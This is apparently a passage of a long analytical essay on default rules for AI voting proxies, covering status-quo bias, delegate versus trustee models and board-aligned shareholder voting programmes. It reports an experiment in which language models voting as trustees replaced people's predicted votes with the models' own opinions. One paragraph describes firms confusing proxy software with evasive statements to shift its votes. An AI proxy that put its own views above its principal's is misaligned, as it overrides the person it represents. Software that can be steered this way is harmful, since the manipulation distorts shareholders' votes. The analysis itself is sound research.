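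Silence becomes more informative if principals know that their proxies will vote "No" unless they reply, because supporters then have a reason to reply and opponents don't. But the default may not become more accurate. Suppose the 400 silent principals on the reference ballot are evenly split, and half of the 200 supporters reply while no opponents do. That leaves 450 expressed supporters, 250 expressed opponents and 300 silent principals, only a third of whom favour the change. Silence is now better evidence of opposition, but the break-even figure has fallen from 37.5% to 16.7% because expressed support is closer to half. The default still defeats the change by 550 to 450, although 550 of the 1,000 principals want it. More than 150 of the 200 silent supporters would have to reply for it to pass.

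Voters can also be silent about the default itself. Someone who leaves the status-quo setting on may like the rule, may assume the company recommends it, or may never have opened the menu. Leaving it on is not evidence of what she thinks about water rates. Even if she read the setting and agreed to it, she accepted a rule for questions she might not answer, and her proxy still has no evidence of whether she wants water rates to change.

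## Whether a proxy should copy or correct the voter's own status-quo bias

Suppose a proxy has good evidence of how a voter fills in her own ballot. She considers the first few questions carefully, but by the twentieth she is tired, the wording confuses her, and she tends to vote "No". If she leaves question 20 to the proxy, it could vote as she would have in that state, or as she would have with a clear head.

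Political theorists have long debated a similar choice between delegates, who vote as the people they represent would, and trustees, who vote for what they judge to be best for those people. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies both terms to AI systems that represent people. It quotes Edmund Burke, who told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgement as well as his industry. Someone represented by an AI proxy can only stop using the product, whereas Burke's electors could vote him out.

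### The case for copying

A voter asks a proxy to cast her vote, and the vote she would have cast reflects her caution and impatience. She has not given the proxy permission to correct her habits. If the proxy may discard one habit because it looks like a mistake, it could also discard her distrust of property developers or her loyalty to a party.

Copying the bias also treats her like people who vote for themselves. If a neighbour with the same opinions and habits gets tired at question 20 and votes "No", officials count his vote. A proxy that removed the same tendency from her vote would put the two of them on opposite sides because she used the software.

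Copying a voter faithfully is difficult to defend when her habits and aims conflict. If she has told the proxy that she wants faster buses, copying the "No" she would give a bus lane when tired follows her habit but defeats her aim. The argument from equal treatment is weaker still, because voters' right to equal votes doesn't require them to make the same mistakes. The Swiss government sends every household a booklet explaining the proposals, and this does no wrong to people who don't read it. A defender of copying can reply that a booklet leaves the decision to the voter, while a correcting proxy doesn't. That is a good reply, but it is an objection to software deciding for people rather than to unequal treatment.

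Even if a proxy should copy the voter's status-quo bias, that would not justify the status-quo default. Swiss voters who found a choice difficult were about 4.7 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. A proxy that copied this tendency might lower its estimate of the chance that a confused voter supports a change from 60% to about 55%. It would still estimate that she probably favoured the change, but the default would make it vote against the change.

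### The case for correcting

A voter's lean towards the status quo may be an error that she would reject if she noticed it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they already had and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% chose their existing service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. Some customers had probably arranged their lives around the service they had, but the two groups' needs are unlikely to have differed so much. A customer who saw these figures might well reconsider her choice.

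A proxy that corrects a voter's choice before she has reconsidered it relies on a guess about what she would say. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, doubts that such guesses can show that status-quo bias is irrational in general. People often prefer the status quo even when they know just as much about the alternatives, so better information would not always change their minds. We also can't simply stipulate that a fully rational version of the voter would ignore the status quo, because that is the point in dispute. The case for correcting her choice therefore needs evidence from the voter herself.

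### The reversal test on a tax rate

Bostrom and Ord offer a way to gather such evidence. They developed it for people who object to raising human intelligence by safe medical means, but it applies to any quantity that could go up or down:

1. A person judges that changing the quantity in one direction would make things worse overall.
2. Ask her about a change in the opposite direction.
3. If she thinks that would also make things worse, ask why the present level is better than those on either side of it.
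4. If she has no good answer, suspect status-quo bias.

The reasoning is that few possible levels are local optimums, where a small move either way makes things worse, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one.

Suppose a town has a property tax of 1% and votes on raising it to 1.1%. A voter tells her proxy that she opposes the increase, and the proxy asks about a cut to 0.9%. If she would welcome the cut, she wants lower taxes, and the proxy can record that. If she opposes the cut too, she needs a reason for preferring 1%. A good reason would be that 1% balances the budget.

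The current level is easier to defend for taxes than for intelligence, because people set tax rates on purpose. Earlier votes may have moved the rate to the level the middle voter wanted, but it still can't be everyone's favourite. Suppose the current rate is 1%, the ideal rates of 1,000 residents are spread evenly from 0.5% to 1.5%, and each resident prefers whichever rate is closer to her ideal. Only the 100 or so residents whose ideal lies between 0.95% and 1.05% should reject both 0.9% and 1.1%. If 300 reject both, something else is influencing about 200 of them, though the count doesn't identify which 200.

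The test is less informative about large changes. In the same town, about 500 residents could sensibly reject both a cut to 0.5% and a rise to 1.5%. Bostrom and Ord accept this limit. They also observe that the test may change fewer minds on economic policy than on altering human beings, and suggest that people may be less biased about the economy because they have more practice thinking about it. The test does not fit some ballots, such as a proposal to legalise divorce or adopt a new constitution, because there is no obvious change in the opposite direction.

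### Reversing twice

A person can pass the reversal test by saying that any change would be too disruptive to make. Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test takes such disruption into account. In their example, a poison enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. A safe gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to compensate, and most people would use it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so people will become cleverer than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent that. Bostrom and Ord conclude that if the higher level is worth keeping, there is a strong case for the therapy even without the poison.

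Suppose a 1% tax pays for $10 million of services, and the voter opposes both raising and cutting the rate.

1. A factory closes, and the 1% rate now raises only about $9.1 million. Would she raise it to 1.1% to keep services at $10 million?
2. If so, suppose the factory later reopens, and the 1.1% rate raises $11 million. Would she cut it back to 1%?

If she would keep the higher rate, she has accepted a 1.1% tax and $11 million of services, the combination she originally rejected. This suggests that her first answer came from attachment to the existing rate. But by the second step 1.1% has become the existing rate, so attachment could explain her second answer instead. The test shows that her answers conflict, but not which one to trust. When the test is applied to intelligence, the second answer is beyond reasonable doubt, because deliberately poisoning people is absurd. Cutting a tax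 after the need for it has passed is ordinary, however, and a voter who would do so has shown no bias.

The two steps use different meanings of "status quo". In the first, she acts to keep services at their current level, and in the second she accepts whatever will happen if nobody acts. The two meanings also differed for California's Proposition 3, because the existing tax rates were due to expire.

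### When favouring the status quo is reasonable

Some defences of the status quo appeal to the cost of switching. The United States might be better off with the metric system and still be right to avoid the expense of adopting it. Bostrom and Ord reply that people easily exaggerate such costs, and that the costs occur once while the benefits continue. If new tax software costs a town $50,000 and saves $20,000 a year, it pays for itself in two and a half years. Risk can also justify keeping things as they are, but because uncertainty alone doesn't favour either side, the expected losses from a change must exceed the expected gains.

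Nebel defends sticking with the status quo when choosing afresh would take too much effort. For example, he always cycles to a given place by the same route, though it may not be the best one. A tired voter could sensibly vote "No" at question 20 for the same reason. But if a software proxy can read the proposal without any effort from her, that reason doesn't justify copying her "No".

*Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) defends the bias more broadly, arguing against Bostrom and Ord that inborn tendencies of this kind probably have some lasting adaptive value. Bostrom and Ord had already answered a related argument about human traits by pointing out that modern life differs greatly from the conditions in which people evolved, and that evolution favours reproduction rather than living well. Even if caution helped early humans survive, that is weak evidence that it helps a voter decide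 on a municipal bond.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended something other than caution. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, argued for a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something of greater value could replace them. People value a particular old library, and not merely the amount of good it does. In a review of Cohen's essays, Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, expresses the idea as a condition. If *x* is the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight that the existing thing deserves, then replacement is justified only if

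*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*).

If the existing library is worth 100 and its extra weight is 15, a new one must be worth more than 115 to justify replacing it. Cohen conceded that conservatism is therefore "an expensive taste".

Bader objects that the new library would also deserve extra weight once it existed. So the town could have good reason to refuse the replacement beforehand and to be glad of it afterwards. *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) suggests that many of Cohen's examples need no special bias, because a thing's history can be part of its value. A proxy doesn't have to settle this dispute, because on either account a principal who wants to save the old library has a reason that concerns the library. Her proxy should record it as her view.

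Nebel uses Cohen's principle to argue that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence might say that either change would damage a valuable way of life. Other reasons could outweigh this one, but it would answer part of Bostrom and Ord's challenge. Nebel also warns that people may use the principle as an excuse, and that it does not justify preserving injustice or harm.

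Cohen's argument doesn't protect everything that exists. In one of Nebel's examples, a genie could move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without any cost or accident. Many people would see no reason to refuse merely because Britain drives on the left now. Similarly, nobody values a 1% tax rate for its own sake, as they might value a library, so Cohen's argument applies to a tax only through what the money preserves.

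Nebel suggests a way to detect the bias that doesn't need a quantity to move up and down, which is to ask whether a person would still prefer an option if she learned that it wasn't the status quo. A proxy could describe the town's services under each tax rate without saying which rate is in force. If the principal's preference disappears, it probably came from the status-quo label, but if it survives, it reflects the principal's view of the options themselves.

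### Which of her choices should count

Economists face the same problem when they try to infer what is good for people from choices that vary with circumstances. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 that one option counts as clearly better for a person only if she never chooses the other when both are available. An observer may first exclude some of her choices, but only with evidence that she misunderstood what she was choosing. By this standard, a voter who supports school spending at the top of a ballot and rejects it at the bottom has shown no clear preference. Her proxy may exclude the later votes if it has evidence that she misread those questions, but not simply because of how she voted.

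Another approach is to make people choose. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues found that requiring new staff to decide about a pension plan, with no default, raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points compared with an opt-in scheme. In the published version, Carroll and colleagues (2009) also modelled when such a requirement is best. It works well if people tend to procrastinate and want very different things, whereas the case for automatic enrolment is stronger if people understand little about finance. Their 2005 version adds that the case for making people choose is stronger when they don't foresee their own procrastination.

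Voters differ greatly in what they want, which favours asking them. Many also know little about a drainage charter. The pension model favours a default when people know little, but it assumes that someone knows which option suits most savers. On a disputed ballot question no one is in that position, and a badly chosen default would affect the whole town, not only the person who left it in place.

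### An experiment with delegates and trustees

Fulay and colleagues tested how language models vote for people when the models use their own judgement about those people's interests. They used versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku that have since been superseded. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, and each model voted on behalf of all of them on 15 subjects. Experts largely agree on five of these subjects, including vaccination, water fluoridation and free trade. The other ten, such as immigration and abortion, are contested. Each subject had two proposals that favoured opposite sides.

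As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how well things would go for her if the proposal passed and if it failed. One method used a short-term score *S* and a long-term score *L* for each outcome. If *w* is the weight on the long term, each outcome is worth

(1 − *w*)*S* + *wL*,

and the trustee votes "Yes" if passing the proposal is worth more than rejecting it. The other method used scores for six five-year periods, *u*₀ to *u*₅, and added them up as

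*u*₀ + *du*₁ + *d*²*u*₂ + … + *d*⁵*u*₅.

A value of *d* close to 1 gives distant years almost full weight. The paper uses α for both *d* and 1 − *w*, so a high α means patience in one formula and impatience in the other.

One imaginary voter, Maria, is a Republican manager who cares for her elderly parents. Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As a trustee, it scored passing the proposal at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and rejecting it at 75 and 50. It gave rejection the better short-term score partly because keeping the status quo would avoid disruption. Maria didn't choose *w*, the weight on the long-term scores, but the trustee votes "Yes" for her if *w* is above one half and "No" otherwise.

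The researchers also asked each model, without giving it a biography, whether each policy would benefit society. The table shows how often the votes on contested subjects matched that model's own answers. The trustee figures give heavy weight to the long term.

| Model or group of voters | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
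| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

All four models moved towards their own opinions when they acted as trustees. Averaged across the models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The models' own answers on contested subjects tended to be liberal, so Republican votes changed most.

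On subjects where experts agree, trustees' votes usually moved towards the expert view. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was an exception, because its answers on tariffs and genetically modified food varied with the wording. These results give only limited support for trustees, because the models' own answers nearly always matched the experts' on these subjects. The improvement may come from the same pull towards those answers that biased the contested votes. To separate good judgement from this pull, researchers would need subjects on which a model's own answers differ from the experts'.

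The experiment used no real voters, so nobody can check whether the delegates predicted Maria correctly or whether the trustees served her. The 19% figure for Republicans may also partly reflect a model's stereotype of them. The experiment did not measure status-quo bias either, but it does show what could replace that bias. A trustee that sets aside a tired voter's "No" to universal healthcare has to substitute another answer, which in this study was usually the model's own "Yes".

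The models' own answers also seem to lean towards the status quo. Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and GPT-4o all answered "No" to longer sentences for violent crime and "No" to a statement that sentences were already sufficient and should probably be reduced. Bostrom and Ord's test treats this pattern as suspicious, although the second statement makes two claims and a model could have answered "No" because it rejected either one. Claude Sonnet answered "No" to both proposals on four of the 15 subjects. A designer who uses such a model to remove a voter's bias should first test the model for the same bias.

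### Counting the same bias twice

Fulay and colleagues describe delegates as systems that imitate past choices. A delegate that learns from past ballots avoids imposing its own judgement, but it also learns the voter's mistakes, because a ballot doesn't record whether the voter was tired.

A principal who has voted on 40 proposals to spend more on schools might have supported 18 of the 20 near the top of the ballot but only 10 of the 20 near the bottom. If choice fatigue alone explains the difference, her considered votes are the first 20, which suggest a 90% chance that she would support the next proposal. All 40 together suggest 70%. A proxy that uses all 40 and needs 80% confidence would treat her as silent, and the status-quo default would then vote "No" for her, even though she supported half of the proposals when she was tired.

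On the reference ballot, the change fails by 650 to 350. If as few as 151 of the 400 silent principals were such people, it would pass under the same default with accurate records, by 501 to 499.

Abstaining when the principal is silent would remove the second count but not always the first. Suppose another resident supported 8 of 20 school proposals near the top of the ballot and none of the 20 near the bottom, where she was tired. Her considered votes show no clear preference, but her whole record suggests an 80% chance that she opposes the next proposal. The proxy mistakes her fatigue for opposition and votes against it, whatever its rule for silence. If the model also leans towards "No", as the chatbots in the moral-dilemma experiments did, a vote against becomes even more likely.

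Real fatigue is much weaker than in these examples. The San Diego estimate implies a loss of about 3 points after 25 extra contests, which would affect only principals whose estimates were already close to the threshold. A designer could reduce that effect by giving less weight to votes from the end of a long ballot. But a resident may have rejected those proposals because they were worse. To distinguish this from fatigue, the proxy would need to compare the resident's votes on similar proposals in different positions, and few people vote often enough for that.

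### Disclosure and the principal's choice

A proxy can avoid much of the conflict between copying and correcting by showing the voter the pattern it has noticed in her votes. It might tell her that she supported 18 of 20 school proposals at the top of the ballot and 10 of 20 at the bottom, and ask whether the later votes reflect what she wants. The proxy can set those votes aside on her authority if she says she was tired, but it should keep them as evidence of her views if she says she had become worried about the cost.

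Fulay and colleagues recommend that any system that departs from people's stated preferences should tell them so explicitly. A voting proxy should show the principal which votes a correction would change, and in which direction, before it takes effect. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. Maria could then learn that her vote on healthcare depends on how much weight the software gives to the long term. She could choose the weight herself, or tell the proxy to ignore such scores and vote with her party.

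A proxy should not preselect whether to copy or correct a voter's status-quo bias, since most users would keep the default. It should require her to choose during setup, which takes one question rather than one for every item on the ballot. If the reversal question shows that she opposes both a higher and a lower tax, the proxy can also ask why. Her answer may reveal a reason for what looked like bias, and the proxy can apply that reason to later ballots.

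Some voters will look at their voting record and decide they like its caution. They may tell the proxy to vote "No" whenever it is unsure, and a proxy that does so is copying a decision they have made. A voter who chose "No" only because they were tired by question 20 has not authorized the proxy to do the same.

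## Shareholder votes that go to the board by default

A voter who tells her proxy to vote "No" whenever it is unsure has chosen a default for questions she hasn't seen. Small shareholders in the oil company ExxonMobil can already do something similar by telling the company once to vote their shares as its board of directors recommends. The company then does so at every later meeting unless they step in. The arrangement doesn't need AI, but it is the closest working example of a rule for casting votes on behalf of people who have expressed no view on the question. However, boards sometimes ask shareholders to approve large changes, so a default of following the board doesn't always favor the status quo.

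### How the standing instruction works

In company law, a proxy is the authority to vote someone else's shares. American rules generally limit it to one meeting, but Exxon wanted an authority that would last beyond that. In September 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, sent the company a no-action letter, meaning they would not recommend enforcement if Exxon ran the programme it had described. The letter is not a ruling that the programme is lawful.

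Davis Polk, the law firm that helped to design the programme, sets out its terms in *New ExxonMobil program for retail shareholders aims to promote greater participation* (2025). Joining is free, and members get a reminder every year. They can cancel at any time, or override the instruction by voting in the usual way. They can apply it to every item or, according to Mondaq's *SEC Gives The Greenlight To Retail Investor Voting Programs*, exclude contested director elections and certain transactions.

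Goldman Sachs received a similar letter on 28 September 2026. The bank plans to promote its programme to current employees and former partners, who together hold more than 7.6% of its shares, and employees will be able to enrol through an internal system. Mondaq's *Division Of Corporation Finance Expands The Roadmap For Retail Voting Instruction Programs* reports the bank's assurances that it won't present enrolment as a condition of employment and that enrolling won't affect pay or promotion. These assurances matter because members' shares will support the board on top executives' pay.

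Tesla's letter, dated a day later, applies more broadly, to any company that runs the same kind of programme. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Staff Grants Broad Relief For Board-Aligned Retail Shareholder Voting Programs* (2026) explains that Tesla also understands the letter to let a company offer its programme to only some of its small shareholders. In principle, a company could invite just the groups that usually support it. Mondaq's *Division Of Corporation Finance Issues Another Retail Voting Program No-Action Letter* adds that one online hub could enrol an investor with several companies at once, and that an instruction can remain in place after she sells all her shares and apply again if she buys more. On the same day, another SEC division let investment funds set up equivalent programmes if all of a fund's independent directors approve the recommendations.

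On 8 October the staff published guidance on which standing voting instructions a company must offer. According to Mayer Brown's *New CFIs On Standing Voting Instructions In Retail Voting Programs* (2026), a company need not offer any instruction except the one to follow its board. It may let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations instead, but it should consider whether they will get those recommendations free of charge and in time to override the vote.

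### The turnout argument

The case for these programmes starts with low turnout among individual shareholders. *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026) gives turnout of about 30% for retail investors (individuals who own shares themselves) and roughly 77% for institutions such as pension funds. Most individuals own too few shares for their vote to matter, so it can be rational not to vote. Before Exxon's 2025 meeting, retail investors held nearly 40% of its shares but voted only a quarter of them, so about 30% of the company belonged to individuals who didn't vote.

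Tesla argued in its request to the SEC that institutions could already authorise votes in advance through specialised platforms, while individuals had no convenient equivalent. Advance authorisation would also save companies money. Tesla paid more than $2 million to firms that sought retail votes for its last two annual meetings.

This is a good argument for letting people vote by standing instruction, but it doesn't explain why the instruction should favour the board. Supporters say small investors want this. Exxon reports that its own shareholders asked for it, and Hunter notes that individuals who vote tend to side with management. But people who don't vote may think differently, and those who do vote don't side with management on every subject. PRI's *Board-Aligned Automatic Voting at Exxon Mobil Corporation* cites data from Broadridge, a company that handles shareholder voting, showing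 that in 2025 retail investors supported environmental and social proposals more than institutions did. Both findings can be true. A shareholder who agrees with the board on nine items out of ten will still have her vote cast for the board's position on the tenth if she doesn't notice it.

Enrolment is at least better evidence than silence, because a shareholder who joins has read an offer and accepted it. Few have joined so far. By 1 March 2026, Exxon's programme had more than 100,000 members holding more than 3% of the company's shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Pension Asks Exxon to Alter ‘Self-Interested’ Voting Program* (2026). Even if all of those shares had previously gone unvoted, the programme had reached only about a tenth of the shares whose owners don't vote. The other non-voters may dislike the offer, but the inattention that keeps people from voting would also keep them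 from enrolling. Hunter reports that retail voting programmes generally saw little use in the 2026 season.

### One option on the menu

James McRitchie, an investor known for filing shareholder proposals, calls the approved design "blatantly one-sided". He would let people set standing instructions based on their own priorities, such as climate protection or limits on executive pay. Those instructions would also raise turnout, so his objection doesn't contradict the turnout argument.

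New York City's comptroller, who oversees pension funds that own Exxon shares, brought the same objection to the company's annual meeting in May 2026. In *Notice of Exempt Solicitation*, Levine (2026) asked other shareholders to support a proposal for more voting options. His main complaint was unequal treatment. A shareholder who trusts the board can vote for years by enrolling once, while one who usually disagrees with it must fill in a form for every meeting.

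Exxon replied that its directors would breach their duties to the company if they promoted positions they had judged to be against its interests. Levine answered that an ordinary voting form already lets shareholders approve, reject or abstain, and nobody takes the "against" box as the board's advice. His answer is persuasive because offering a choice is different from recommending it. The October guidance also accepts that a programme may follow someone other than the board, but it covers federal rules, and directors' duties come from state law.

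Levine also objects to the timing. He quotes the law professor Christina Sautter, who says that Exxon votes members' shares on about the day it files the document setting out the agenda, before any shareholder has seen it. A member who disagrees must remember to read the document and cast a new vote. The only prompt she gets is an annual reminder that she is enrolled. An AI voting proxy that knew enough about her could alert her when the agenda included something she would care about.

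Exxon's shareholders rejected Levine's proposal, with 23.5% in favour. The board opposed it, so the programme cast its members' votes against a proposal to change the programme. Those votes hardly affected the result. If the enrolled shares made up 3% of the company and would otherwise have gone unvoted, support without them would have been about 24.6%.

Opponents have also challenged the programme at the SEC and in court. Two weeks after Exxon's no-action letter appeared, As You Sow and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, two groups that represent activist shareholders, asked the SEC to withdraw it, according to ICCR's *Request for Reconsideration and Rescission of No-Action Letter* (2025). In October 2025, a Florida police pension fund sued Exxon and its directors, alleging that the programme breaks federal rules and entrenches the board. The case moved to a federal court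 in Texas in August 2026, and Gunderson Dettmer reported no ruling on its merits as of late October.

### How far the votes could move a result

In Goldman Sachs's 2025 pay vote, holders of about a third of the votes cast objected to $80 million in retention bonuses for the bank's two top executives, and owners of about a quarter of its shares didn't vote. Out of every 100 shares, about 50 supported the board, 25 opposed it and 25 weren't voted. At most, a board default could have added all 25 unvoted shares to the board's side, making the count 75 to 25 and reducing opposition from 33% to 25% without anyone changing their mind.

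No programme would come close to that, because enrolment is voluntary. The table shows smaller possibilities, on the assumption that Goldman's retail investors held 30% of its shares, as Hunter reports, and left 70% of those unvoted, which is typical for individuals.

| Previously unvoted shares that go to the board | Per 100 shares | Opposition, as a share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.3% |
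| As many as enrolled at Exxon | 3 | 32.1% |
| As many as employees and former partners hold | 7.6 | 30.3% |
| All unvoted retail shares | 21 | 26.0% |
| All unvoted shares | 25 | 25.0% |

The middle row probably overstates the programme's effect, since many employees and former partners probably voted already. At Exxon's level of enrolment, opposition would have fallen by just over one percentage point.

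The board won the Goldman vote anyway, but a third of votes went against it, the strongest protest over pay in the bank's history. Directors might take opposition from a quarter of votes less seriously. In a closer contest, the default could also decide the outcome, because the board's opponents would need a larger majority of the remaining votes.

### When brokers voted for their clients

Most individual shareholders in the United States hold their shares through a broker, and for decades brokers voted on behalf of clients who sent no instructions. Rule 452 of the New York Stock Exchange allows this when the exchange considers a question routine. Brokers usually voted with management, so clients who didn't respond usually ended up supporting the board. The rule was much closer to a status-quo default than Exxon's programme is, because shareholders didn't have to sign up.

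The exchange treated uncontested director elections as routine until 2010. That year a federal law, the Dodd-Frank Act, also barred brokers from voting on executive pay without shareholders' instructions. In 2012 the exchange extended the restriction to several governance changes that boards supported, such as ending staggered terms for directors. If such a change needs a majority of all shares, including unvoted ones, a missing broker vote has the same effect as a vote against it. In those cases, restricting broker votes strengthened the default of keeping the existing rules.

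Proskauer's *Corp Fin Allows Auto Voting for Retail Shareholders* connects these limits to the new programmes. Lower retail turnout and fewer broker votes have caused difficulties for companies with many small shareholders. A standing instruction could recover some of the votes that boards once received automatically, though the shareholder now has to agree to it.

Brokers still vote on a few questions, and Exxon's 2026 results suggest how much difference their votes make. ExxonMobil's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists about 480 million broker non-votes, shares that brokers represented but could not vote, on every item except the ratification of the company's auditors. That item had none, so brokers evidently voted those shares. Support for the auditors was 96.4%. If every broker vote was in favour, support among other shareholders was 95.8%, and the brokers added only about half a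 point. Mirrored voting would have left support at 95.8%.

The brokers' votes had little effect on the auditor vote, because hardly anyone opposed the auditors, but they had a larger effect on reported attendance. Exxon reported that 87.8% of its shares took part in the meeting. Without the shares that brokers voted only on the auditors, the figure would have been about 76%. The higher figure is a poor measure of shareholder interest because it includes the shares of clients who had sent no instructions.

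### The board's side and the status quo

At the same meeting, Exxon's board asked shareholders to approve moving the company's legal home from New Jersey, where it had been for 144 years, to Texas, so following the board meant voting for change. The board also opposed two shareholder proposals, Levine's and one for an independent chair, and shareholders who followed it there voted to keep things as they were.

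The next table shows what would have happened on each of these items if someone had cast all the broker non-votes by a fixed rule. Brokers are not allowed to do this, but the shares are a good stand-in for silent principals because their owners had sent no instructions.

| Proposal | Board's advice | Actual support | Support if non-votes followed the board | Support if non-votes went to the status quo |
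|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to Texas | For | 71.2% | 75.1% | 61.5% |
| Independent chair | Against | 15.2% | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| More options for retail voters | Against | 23.5% | 20.3% | 20.3% |

The two rules give identical results on the shareholders' proposals, but on the Texas move their results differ by nearly 14 points, with one above the actual result and the other below it. If a product described its setting as "vote conservatively", an investor wouldn't know which rule it used.

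Exxon's move to Texas also shows why a shareholder might want to be cautious about a board's own proposals. Levine warned that Texas law would let the board require an investor to own $1 million in stock before submitting a proposal, or 3% of the company before suing directors on the company's behalf. Exxon's board had said it was not adopting such provisions for now. Levine pointed out that it had not bound itself, whereas another company moving to Texas had written opt-outs into its new charter. A shareholder whose standing instruction supported the move may have helped weaken her own ability to challenge the board later.

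A merger between Tesla and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, could provide a larger example. Schneider (2026), in *Neue Tesla-Regel könnte den Weg für eine SpaceX-Fusion ebnen*, reports that many investors and analysts expect one. There is no official plan. Tesla's shareholders would have to approve the merger, and small investors hold about 40% of its tradable shares. If they voted at the average retail rate of 28%, nearly 29% of all tradable shares would go unvoted. Members can exclude mergers from their standing instruction to vote with the board. Those whose instruction covers every item would automatically vote for the merger, one of the biggest changes a company can make, unless they overrode the instruction or the board opposed the deal.

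Company ballots may soon change. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to end its oversight of shareholder proposals and leave the subject to the states, according to The Straits Times' *US SEC proposes to end shareholder vote oversight, a blow to reformers*. Activists expect to lose influence. If fewer of their proposals reach a vote, a board default will less often block changes they want and will mostly support the board's own candidates, pay and plans. Mondaq describes a related proposal that would make it easier for companies to vote shares at their own discretion.

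### AI in shareholder voting

Institutions also tend to vote on matters they have no view on. In the speech *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Daly (2026), who directs the SEC division that oversees investment managers, traces this habit to a 1988 letter from the Department of Labor. The letter said that managing a pension plan's shares includes voting them in its members' interests. Over time, managers came to believe that they had to vote on everything, and many bought recommendations from a few firms that advise on voting. Daly argues that these firms have gained power over companies without owning shares in them.

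Daly encouraged managers to reconsider the habit of voting on everything. According to Mondaq's *SEC Investment Management Director Questions 'Vote-All' Proxy Practices*, he said that an index fund, which tracks a list of shares, might reasonably decide not to vote on some matters. Many managers vote anyway because abstaining looks riskier to their compliance departments. Daly's reasoning favours abstaining when a voter has no view. That is in tension with the retail programmes, which are promoted as raising turnout among people who haven't studied the agenda, although those people have at least chosen the voting rule.

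JPMorgan's AI system, Proxy IQ, addresses one of Daly's complaints by letting the bank vote without depending on another firm's recommendations. But a model that helps vote so many clients' shares also concentrates influence. Any bias in its judgements would affect votes at thousands of companies in the same season, much as the advisers' policies did.

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* proposed personal AI representatives for small investors. Such a representative would meet McRitchie's objection, because it could follow a shareholder's wishes on climate or pay instead of sending every vote to the same side. It would still need a rule for proposals on which her wishes are unknown. The easiest rule is to follow the board's recommendation, because there is one for nearly every item and following it requires no judgement about which option is the status quo.

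Voting with the board by default is convenient, but it lets a company gain by confusing the software as well as by persuading it. The company writes much of the material that the software would read, including the board's statement against each shareholder proposal. A long, evasive statement that pushed the model's confidence below its threshold would turn a vote against the board into a vote for it. Abstaining in doubtful cases would at least halve the company's gain. The board's opponents could also try manipulation, as Andrew Hall did in his Disney test, but they would have to make the software confident enough to vote against the board.

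The communications firm Kekst CNC has reportedly found that chatbots tend to side with activists against companies. Firms of this kind advise companies in such disputes, so the finding needs independent confirmation. If the finding is right, the bias would still affect the votes a model casts with high confidence, and only the rest would go to the board by default. A shareholder's votes could then depend more on the model's confidence than on her own views.

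Getting votes from such software to the company is a practical obstacle. The October guidance seems to allow a service that publishes free recommendations early, whether a person or a model writes them. It less clearly allows software that gives each investor different advice. Brokers control another route. In November 2026, Reuters' *Robinhood faces shareholder challenge as SEC loosens proxy oversight* described a resolution from As You Sow to the brokerage Robinhood, which helped to create Tesla's programme. The resolution asks Robinhood to review letting customers use an independent voting service of their choice. As You Sow would ideally like a programme similar to the one at the fund manager Vanguard, whose clients choose among several voting policies, including one that follows management and one that tends to support environmental and social proposals.

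## Whether the rule favours incumbents and existing policy in public votes

A status-quo default in a public vote supports the existing law, even when the government wants to change it. This differs from a shareholder's default of following the board, which supports the people who run the company whether or not they propose changes. The status-quo default helps office-holders keep their jobs only if a designer extends it to elections for office, and it helps the left or the right only where existing law already favours that side.

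### How a law outlives its support

When 40% of principals are silent, a change needs more than 83.3% of expressed votes to pass, so an existing law survives if at least 16.7% of expressed votes support it. Repealing a reform is also a change, so a reform that passes gets the same protection as the law it replaced.

Suppose the reference ballot asks whether to close a high street to cars. Closure has 350 supporters and 250 opponents, and the other 400 votes go to the status quo by default, so the street stays open by 650 votes to 350. If the council had closed the street a year earlier without a public vote, and the ballot asked whether to reopen it, the same people with the same opinions would keep it closed by 750 to 250. If the silent proxies abstained, the street would end up closed in both cases.

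The closure could then stay in place even after losing most of its support. If only 120 of the 600 people with known views still supported it, a vote to reopen the street would fail by 520 to 480.

If a share *s* of voters is silent, a policy that is already law survives a vote against an alternative as long as it wins at least (1 − 2*s*)/(2(1 − *s*)) of the expressed votes. There is a range of expressed vote shares, *s*/(1 − *s*) wide, in which either policy would survive if it were already law, so the outcome there depends on which one was.

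| Silent share | Support an existing law needs to survive | Range in which history decides |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.4% | 11.1 points |
| 20% | 37.5% | 25 points |
| 30% | 28.6% | 42.9 points |
| 40% | 16.7% | 66.7 points |
| 50% | 0% | 100 points |

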